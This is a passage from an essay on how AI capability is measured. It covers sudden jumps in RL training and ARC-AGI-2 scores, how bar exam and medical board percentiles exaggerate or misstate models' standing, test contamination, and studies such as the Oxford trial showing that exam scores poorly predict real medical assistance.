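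Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems the original model could not solve even by luck. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of programs worked, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

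This counts against the view that reinforcement learning can only refine what a model already does, though the partial credit shows that the model could make progress before it produced any complete solution. The sudden jump is less puzzling when success is measured in log-odds. A model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from, so it learns faster as its successes become more common. If the log-odds of success rose at a constant rate, going from 0.01% to 1% would take about as long as going from 1% to 50%, and a chart of success rates would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Real training needn't be that regular, but *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) also attributes both the plateau and the jump to how learning proceeds during training.

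The disagreement about new abilities may be partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by improving the simple steps a model combines into a solution. A ten-step solution works about 0.1% of the time if each step works half the time, and about 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. Whether to call that a new skill or an improvement in ten existing ones seems to me a matter of definition. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes measuring what the model can do before training, since the effect of the training depends on it.

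Researchers can also forecast the results of reinforcement learning, but not very far ahead. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation, except at the start of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitted curves reliably predict mathematics scores up to about twice the computation used to fit them, but are less dependable for coding and planning. OpenAI's earlier HumanEval forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase in computation.

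### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2 is a useful test case because its best scores rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in a year and a half. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that an ARC-AGI-2 task takes people about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as an ARC-AGI-1 task.

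The first score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the second from IntuitionLabs. The scores from December 2025 to April 2026 are companies' own figures, collected by the website There's An AI For That. The rest come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and table of results.

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | −3.5 |
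| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | 1.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 1.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 2.2 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 2.4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 3.1 |

The step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, about a month apart, does look like a jump. The log-odds rose by 1.7, more than in the next four months together. But other systems scored between the two. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1%, and IntuitionLabs notes that ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system from the company Poetiq six days before GPT-5.2's result. Poetiq's system refined a model's answers, so a better test setup could already get much of the later score. The rest of the rise was fast, but there were many intermediate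 scores.

The scores of weaker models from October and November 2026 are also spread across the range. ARC Prize lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 1.9%, Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 23.5%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini at 49.3%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61.3% and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7%. If an ability emerges suddenly, few models should score in the middle. This seems to happen on ARC-AGI-3, where the models listed for those weeks scored either below 6% or above 97%.

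These results do not quite test Wei and colleagues' definition, which compares models by size, because the models in the table also differ in training method and in how much computation they spend on each answer. Scores near either end of the scale are imprecise too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, gives the size of the semi-private test set as 120 tasks. On a set that size, 3% is about four solved tasks and 95.8% is five failures, so slow progress before May 2025 would barely have shown in the scores.

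The same post estimates that people averaged 53% or lower, because about five of the nine or ten who tried each task solved it. On that estimate, the best models overtook the average participant in December 2025, though nothing about the task changes at 53%.

### What a threshold can still mean

If ability is continuous, most thresholds are set by people, but they can still matter a great deal. Suppose a job takes someone 20 minutes, and checking a model's attempt takes five. Trying the model first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. A model that improves from 20% to 30% has made modest progress, but using it now saves time instead of wasting it. Someone who could check its attempts faster would have found it useful earlier.

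OpenAI's complexity threshold is also a line of this kind, because its position depends on how large a gap counts as visible. It describes how the two models compare, and doesn't show that either has suddenly gained or lost an ability.

Some lower limits seem real, such as the single layer that wasn't enough for long addition. But a score of zero is poor evidence of such a limit. A model that fails 100 independent questions could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and the success rate on Sun and colleagues' puzzles rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in a single training run.

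## How exam pass marks and percentiles are set, and how models are placed on them

A pass mark is a threshold chosen in advance, while a percentile depends on who else sat the exam. In GPT-4's best-known exam result, OpenAI reported that the model had passed the bar exam and placed in about the top 10% of test takers. Later scrutiny has largely supported the pass but not the top 10% placement.

### What the bar exam contains

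The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day test that 41 US states and other jurisdictions used in 2025.

| Part | Content | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

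Most of the multiple-choice questions describe an invented dispute, and some details are there only to distract. Twenty-five of the 200 questions are experimental and don't count toward the score. In the performance test, candidates get a file of facts and a small library of law from an imaginary state, and must write a legal document, such as a memo. They must rely on the law in the library even if it contradicts what they learned. There is generally no minimum score for any one part, so good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

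### How examiners make different sittings comparable

The questions change every February and July, and some tests are harder than others. NCBE corrects for this by equating. Each new multiple-choice test includes some old questions, which form a miniature version of the whole test. If this year's candidates do better on the old questions than earlier candidates did, they are a stronger group, and their scores should be higher. If they do equally well on the old questions but get fewer of the new ones right, the new test is harder, and the same number of right answers converts to a higher scaled score. Case (2020), a former director of testing at NCBE, explains that a scaled score of 135 should therefore represent the same proficiency in July 2004 as in February 2007.

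Epoch AI's capabilities index solves a similar problem by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them, whereas NCBE links exams through questions that several groups of candidates have answered.

Examiners can't equate essays like this, because there are only a few questions and candidates would remember them. Graders also tend to judge essays against one another. Average essay grades in February are about the same as in July, even though February's candidates are weaker as a group. Most states therefore convert essay grades to the multiple-choice scale:

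scaled score = M + S × (raw − m) / s

m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's raw essay grades, and M and S are those of the same group's multiple-choice scores. In Case's example, a group's total scores on ten essays, each marked from 1 to 6, have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5.2. A candidate with a total of 29 is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean. If the group's multiple-choice scores have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15, that candidate's scaled essay score is about 108.

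The conversion keeps the candidates in the same order and doesn't fix how many pass, so everyone in a sitting could pass if they were all good enough. But it requires a group of candidates whose essays the same graders have marked, and a language model tested on its own doesn't have one.

### How experts and states choose a pass mark

Equating keeps the meaning of a score steady, but someone still has to decide what score is enough to pass. A common way is the Angoff method, in which a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent to practise. For each question, every panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question, then add up the averages. If the averages for three questions are 90%, 60% and 45%, the borderline candidate would be expected to score 1.95 out of 3, so the pass mark would be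 65%.

In item response theory terms, the panel chooses a level of ability and works out the score a candidate at that level should get. The result depends on what the panellists mean by "just competent" and how well they can guess what such a person would know. Organisers often let them discuss their estimates, look at real candidates' results and revise their estimates.

NextGen, a new version of the bar exam, was due to launch in July 2026. NCBE (2025) recommended a pass mark between 610 and 620 on its scale of 500 to 750. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for this range, including a standard-setting study with a panel of more than 80 people. NCBE also studied how scores on the old and new exams correspond and how many people would pass at each mark. The recommended range corresponds point for point to 260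 to 270 on the old exam.

NCBE recommended a range because the states, usually through their supreme courts, make the final decision. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, eight jurisdictions required 260 in 2025, nineteen required 270, and the rest required a score in between. In July 2025, about 2,600 people scored from 260 to 269, which was enough to pass in some places but not in others. Equating can't determine how to balance the risk that a lower mark admits lawyers who serve clients badly against the risk that a higher one keeps out people who would have been competent.

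States also change their pass marks. Washington's supreme court lowered its mark to 260 for February 2026 and applied the change to scores going back to July 2020, so someone who scored 262 in 2021 could now apply for a licence without retaking the exam. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists more changes made with the new exam. Illinois raised its mark from 266 to 620 on the new scale, which is equivalent to 270 on the old one, and Iowa lowered its mark from 266 to the equivalent of 260.

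None of this changes whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 passes. Even in 2018, when The Bar Examiner listed pass marks as high as 280, GPT-4's score of 298 would have passed and GPT-3.5's 213 failed everywhere.

### The models' bar exam scores

Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave GPT-3.5 a practice paper for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. They tried seven ways of asking the questions, and the model did best when they told it to rank its top three answers. With the best prompt and settings, its first choice was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. It reached a passing level in only two subjects, evidence and torts. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would soon pass this part of the exam.

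GPT-4 did so within three months. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 got 75.7% of a newer practice paper right, while ChatGPT got 49.2%. GPT-4 beat the student average in five of seven subjects but fell below it in torts and constitutional law.

For the written parts, the researchers used the July 2022 questions and gave the models one sub-question at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. A law professor and a practising lawyer, who both co-wrote the paper, agreed on the grades. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance test, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance test. GPT-4's mistakes included miscalculating how to divide the assets of an invalid trust. The totals were 297 for GPT-4 and 213 for ChatGPT. OpenAI's table gives 298 for GPT-4 and lists the 213 under GPT-3.5.

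Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked both halves of the score. He ran the multiple-choice test 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The written half is much less certain. Official graders are trained, use a detailed marking guide for each question, and practise on 30 essays until their scores are consistent. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers published by state bars, and the scores those samples received are unknown. The two graders also knew they were marking a model's work, though other lawyers they asked to assess some of the answers rated them at least as highly.

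The conversion from grades to points adds more uncertainty. Katz and colleagues' figures match a simple proportion: 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, or 140 of the 200 points for writing. But a real candidate's points depend on how other candidates did. In Case's imaginary group, whose average grade was 4.0, an essay average of 4.2 would scale to about 146. If more lenient graders had given the same group an average of 4.5, a 4.2 would scale to about 131.

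GPT-4 would still have passed with much lower essay marks. It scored 28 points above the pass mark of 270, so its average writing grade would have had to fall from 4.2 to below about 3.4 for it to fail. That threshold is closer to ChatGPT's grades than to GPT-4's own, and Katz and colleagues found ChatGPT's answers clearly worse. ChatGPT missed relevant rules and discussed irrelevant ones.

### The top 10% of which test takers?

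OpenAI did not explain where its bar exam percentile came from. The National Conference of Bar Examiners published no official percentiles at the time, so people relied on charts that Illinois had released for its own similar exam. Katz and colleagues noted in a footnote to an early draft of their paper that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a recent chart, which was for February 2019.

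Most people who take the bar exam in February already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters score lower, so a given score beats a larger share of candidates in February than in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against several groups of test-takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
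|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed, but the 48th is his figure for a score of 300.

The July row comes straight from a chart, but Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives

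percentile = 100 × Φ((score − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. He took the mean, 287.6, from NCBE data and worked out the standard deviation, about 35, from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed everyone below 270.

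The 15th percentile for writing is the roughest of these figures. Martínez treated anyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed, although some of those people would have passed because of their multiple-choice answers. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's position by a few percentile points. But he calculates that if GPT-4's essays had deserved nine points less, it would have been below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

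Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), but promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. They called the figure conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with February's candidates, and Martínez's July chart, from 2018, also predates the pandemic.

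Official score distributions, now available, support Martínez. Interpolating between The Bar Examiner's 2025 figures puts GPT-4's score of 298 at about the 90th percentile in February and the 60th in July. Among July candidates who scored at least 270, it is at about the 43rd. GPT-3.5's score of 213 is at about the 6th percentile in February and the 2nd in July, lower than OpenAI's estimate of the 10th. GPT-4's lead over its predecessor was therefore still very large.

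On the bar exam, GPT-4 did better than a typical candidate and about as well as a typical successful one, and its multiple-choice answers were much stronger than its essays. Even the comparison with successful candidates is hard to interpret because, as Martínez notes, a bar candidate gains almost nothing professionally from scoring above the pass mark, whereas a higher LSAT score can get someone into a better law school. A high score also does not by itself establish that a person or a model would be a good lawyer.

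### How percentiles can magnify a gap

The largest jump in percentile came on a 250-question multiple-choice exam that trainee plastic surgeons in the United States take every year. In *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, Freedman and Nappier (2023) estimated that GPT-3.5 got 51% of the 2021 exam right and GPT-4 got 78%. Those scores put GPT-3.5 at the 3rd percentile of trainees and GPT-4 at the 97th.

A gain of 27 percentage points became a gain of 94 percentile points because the trainees' scores were close together. The exam's official conversion table shows this. Its last two columns cover trainees in the six-year programme that people enter straight after medical school.

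| Correct answers, 2021 | All trainees | First-year trainees | Sixth-year trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3rd | 16th | 0 |
| 60% | 23rd | 67th | 3rd |
| 66% | 48th | 88th | 12th |
| 70% | 69th | 98th | 39th |
| 75% | 91st | 98th | 81st |
| 78% | 97th | 100th | 93rd |

About two-thirds of trainees scored between 58% and 73%. A trainee who improved from 60% to 70% would overtake nearly half of the others, while one who improved from 78% to 83% would overtake only the top 3%. The standard deviation was about 7 percentage points, so GPT-4's lead was nearly four standard deviations. If the trainees' scores had been twice as spread out, the same answers would have moved GPT from about the 17th percentile to the 83rd.

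The comparison group matters here too. A score of 60% beats two-thirds of first-year trainees but only 3% of sixth-years. Many programmes also set the pass mark at the 30th percentile, so it depends on other people's results, unlike the bar exam's. If every trainee improved by the same amount, just as many would fail.

A small error in a score can also cause a large error in the percentile. Freedman and Nappier had limited access to GPT-4, so they gave it only the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong and assumed it would get the rest right. When they tested 25 of the rest, from the 2022 paper, GPT-4 missed three. If it also missed 12% of the questions GPT-3.5 got right on the 2021 paper, its score would fall from 78% to about 72%, and its percentile from the 97th to the 80th. On the 2022 paper, the same correction would lower its score from 75% to about 68.5%, and its percentile from the 88th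 to about the 54th. A sample of 25 is too small to make these corrections precise, but it does show that the published percentiles are probably too high.

Prompts can have a similar effect. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, once with a bare request to answer and once with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. The share of right answers rose from 70.9% to 79.5% with the detailed prompt, which moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed the exam.

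### The same percentage on different exams

GPT-4's estimated 78% would have put it near the top of the plastic surgery exam. The later model GPT-4o also got 78% on Japan's surgical board exam, but that was below the examinees' average of 90%. It did outscore them in heart and blood vessel surgery, with 98% to their 91%. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training by Assessing GPT-4 and GPT-4o* reports that GPT-4 got 55% on the same board exam.

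The orthopaedic review *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* includes a study in which ChatGPT answered 47% of the questions on a training exam correctly. That score put it at the 40th percentile among first-year trainees, the 8th among second-years and the 1st among those in their third to fifth years. The same result could therefore be accurately described as close to that of a typical trainee or worse than that of nearly all trainees, depending on which year group is used for comparison.

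The pass mark on Germany's written medical licensing exam is 60%. According to *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-3.5 averaged 58% over three exam papers and GPT-4 averaged 85%. GPT-3.5 failed two of the papers but passed the third with 61%. GPT-4 scored 91% on that paper.

Small models have since caught up with the early results on the bar exam. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to train on a single graphics processor. They gave it multiple-choice bar questions using many combinations of prompt, answer format and settings. The median score was 45%, about what GPT-3.5 had averaged on a similar paper. Training the model on just 20 questions from each of seven subjects raised the median to 54%, and the best combination reached 67%, nearly the human average of 67.5%. The 67% overstates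 how well the model does, because the researchers found that combination by trying many on the test itself. The median is closer to what someone would get without knowing the best settings, and it is still well below the human average.

### Where human scales run out

A percentile stops being informative once a model beats everyone in the comparison group. In October 2022, 321 family medicine trainees at the University of Toronto averaged 56.9% on a test. *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 57.4%, almost the same as the average trainee. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, ten points more than the best trainee, but any score from 73% to 100% would have given it the same rank.

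At that stage, the percentage of right answers can still separate models, until they start getting everything right. This happened in 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school pupils. AFP reported that July, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks for their AI systems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026).

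Full marks put both systems level with the top 1% of an exceptionally strong group, but the contest has only six problems, so the score gives little evidence of how much better they might be. A system with a 61% chance of solving each problem would get all six right about one time in twenty, and would then have the same score as a system that never failed. The result also can't show which company's system is stronger, or whether either is better than the seven pupils.

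## What a passed exam says about doing the work

Pass marks and percentiles compare a model with human candidates. Whether a pass also shows that the model can do the work those candidates go on to do depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark's construct validity as the extent to which its scores support claims about the ability in question.

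People who treat a passed bar exam as news about legal work are making an inference in three steps:

1. The model passed the exam.
2. People who pass the exam can do the job.
3. So the model can do the job.

The conclusion also assumes that a pass is as good evidence about a model as it is about a person. Examiners leave many skills out of an exam because almost every candidate already has them. A bar exam, for example, doesn't need to test whether law graduates can remember what a client said the day before or tell when the client hasn't understood. A model that passes may lack these skills, so anyone choosing one for legal work has reason to test them.

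Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds(competent, given a pass) = odds(competent) × P(pass if competent) / P(pass if not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that competent candidates pass an exam 90% of the time and incompetent ones 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent by 4.5. If 80% of the people who sit the exam are competent, a person who passes has a 95% chance of being competent. If we thought before the exam that a model had only a 10% chance of being able to do the job, a pass raises that to 33%. The exam is equally good in both cases, and the results differ because the starting probabilities do. If memorised answers let an incompetent model pass 60% of the time, the 33% falls to 14%.

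### Scores that come from memory

Contamination is the most obvious way for a model to pass without the ability. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and gets a share s of the other questions right, its score is

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that has memorised 15% of an exam's questions and can answer 55% of the rest scores about 62%. If the pass mark is 60%, memorisation turns a fail into a pass.

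Past exam papers and their answers are all over the internet, and researchers can expose more test questions when they test models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies that exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. OpenAI may not have trained on all of these, but outsiders can't check.

Only a developer can search a model's training data for exam questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A search for exact text also misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, though the newer questions may also be harder. Writing new questions is the safest method, but it is expensive.

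An easier option is to alter old questions so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They replaced the right option with "none of the other answers" in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. Every model did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, and by 16 and 9 points for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

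A model that had only learned to associate symptoms with a familiar answer would fail in this way. But the change also makes the questions harder for a test taker who reasons through them, because they now have to rule out every other option instead of recognising a good one. Models may also choose "none" less often for reasons unrelated to medicine. The experiment shows that the original scores overstated how robust the models' reasoning was, but not how much of the loss was due to memory. The two reasoning models lost less, which suggests that the problem has been shrinking, though DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to only six questions.

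The format of a question can still affect newer models' answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 a description of an asthma attack that needed emergency care. When the models had to reply with a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. This was a single case, chosen because it caused trouble, but memory can't explain the difference between formats, since the medical content was identical.

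### Hard for people, easy for models

Examiners can usually assume that a person who answers the hard questions also knows the basics. That assumption is much less safe for a language model, which may get questions wrong that people find easy.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory to estimate how hard the questions in six datasets were for language models, based on answers from more than 4,000 models per dataset. It compared these estimates with measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems (GSM8K) and −0.08 on another (MATH). Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH (a correlation of 0.56) but with easier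 ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

Some of these measures are also poor guides to what people find hard. A long question, for example, can be easy for everyone. Comparing models' mistakes with those of real test takers would be better, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that did something close to this. That study estimated difficulty from the answers of 65 language models and found a correlation of 0.35 with the difficulty implied by human answers. The two estimates are therefore related, but one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

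Human labels failed more surprisingly on a test of Arabic grammar, spelling and comprehension. Three annotators rated each of its 150 questions as easy, medium or hard. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median accuracy of 35 models was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium and 54% on hard. Only 26 questions were rated hard, so the rise from 50% to 54% may mean little. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, got 73% of the hard questions right and 58% of the easy ones. The two best model families declined more as expected, from about 76% to 69%.

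Models are also bad at predicting what people will find difficult. Wang and colleagues had several models label the difficulty of 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. GPT-4.1 did best at the default settings, labeling 53.5% correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing. The more capable GPT-5.4 did worse because it tended to underestimate the difficulty. A test developer who used it to write hard questions could end up with an exam too easy for students.

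A model that scores 75% on an exam can have gaps that would be unusual in a person with the same score. The person would mostly miss difficult questions, where a supervisor would expect trouble, but the model may also get things wrong that no supervisor would think to check.

### What benchmarks leave out

Exams also test only part of a job. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 38% drew on human exams and other existing material. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

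One example is AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. That is sensible for students working by hand, but it means a model's AIME score doesn't predict how well it would handle the larger, messier numbers that engineers and accountants regularly meet.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and many judgements, such as whether a task is realistic, have no clear answer. Still, the figure for complete real-world tasks is worrying unless it is wrong by a lot.

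### The Oxford trial

Medicine provides the best direct test of whether exam knowledge carries over to practice, because researchers have compared the same models on licensing questions, on written cases and with members of the public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the University of Oxford trial. Bean also led the benchmark review.

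Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant had up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

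| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. They named one in a little under half of cases, which suggests that people would have been better off with a search engine.

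The table shows roughly where correct answers were lost. Models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they saw the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants' written answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

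The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants who had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage. One described a terrible headache and a stiff neck, and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The other said that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room.

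Exam scores did not predict this. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% needed to pass. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions on a condition right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. Across models and scenarios, the two kinds of score were largely uncorrelated. Using a language model to play the patient didn't predict the participants' results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

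Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." That seems a fair reading for these three models, with some qualifications. The participants were acting out invented illnesses, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. The comparison of 95% with 34% also somewhat overstates the models' advantage. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be correct. Participants named only 1.3 on average. The models alone were also much less impressive at deciding what to do than at identifying conditions, and what to do is arguably what a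 sick person most needs to know.

The biggest qualification is that the trial ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4o it used by the time the results came out. The company told The New York Times that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking follow-up questions addresses one of the two places where information got lost, since a model that asks about the headache's onset doesn't depend on the patient to mention it.

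### Do newer models ask the right questions?

Doctors get much of the information they need by asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 cases. Candidates taking a licensing exam don't have to gather this history, because each question already includes the relevant parts.

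*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models diagnose when they have to collect the information themselves. It turns 1,000 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or order tests, which return the results from the original case. After at most 50 questions and tests, it has to give a diagnosis. For comparison, each model also diagnoses every case from the complete file.

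The last column of the table shows how the other models did when they only had to make the diagnosis, using the questions, answers and test results from consultations by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer.

| Model | Complete file | Own consultation | GLM's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
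| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower when it had to run the consultation. The ranking also changed. A hospital that chose by the first column would pick GPT-6 Luna, which came third at running the consultation, the task closer to a doctor's work. With GLM's consultations, the three weakest models recovered about two-thirds of the points they had lost, so their main problem was poor questions. But even GLM's consultations missed a lot. With them, GPT-6 Luna still scored nearly 28 points lower than it did with the complete file.

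Some of the loss was unavoidable. The complete file includes tests that nearly reveal the diagnosis, which a doctor wouldn't yet have during a consultation. The journal also picks unusual cases. Without doctors' scores on the same consultations, nobody can say how far short the models fall. The patients were simulated, which the Oxford trial found to be a poor substitute for real ones, and the seven models didn't include the strongest of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The study does establish that a model can be good at diagnosis from a file and much worse at assembling one, and that this was still true of some current models two years after the Oxford trial.

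Expert users don't remove the problem entirely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 doctors each make 16 pairs of decisions about skin conditions, without telling them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of its wrong answers.

### Tests made from paid work

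Exams may be a poor guide to how well a model can do a job, so testers can give models tasks from the job itself. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 did this, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

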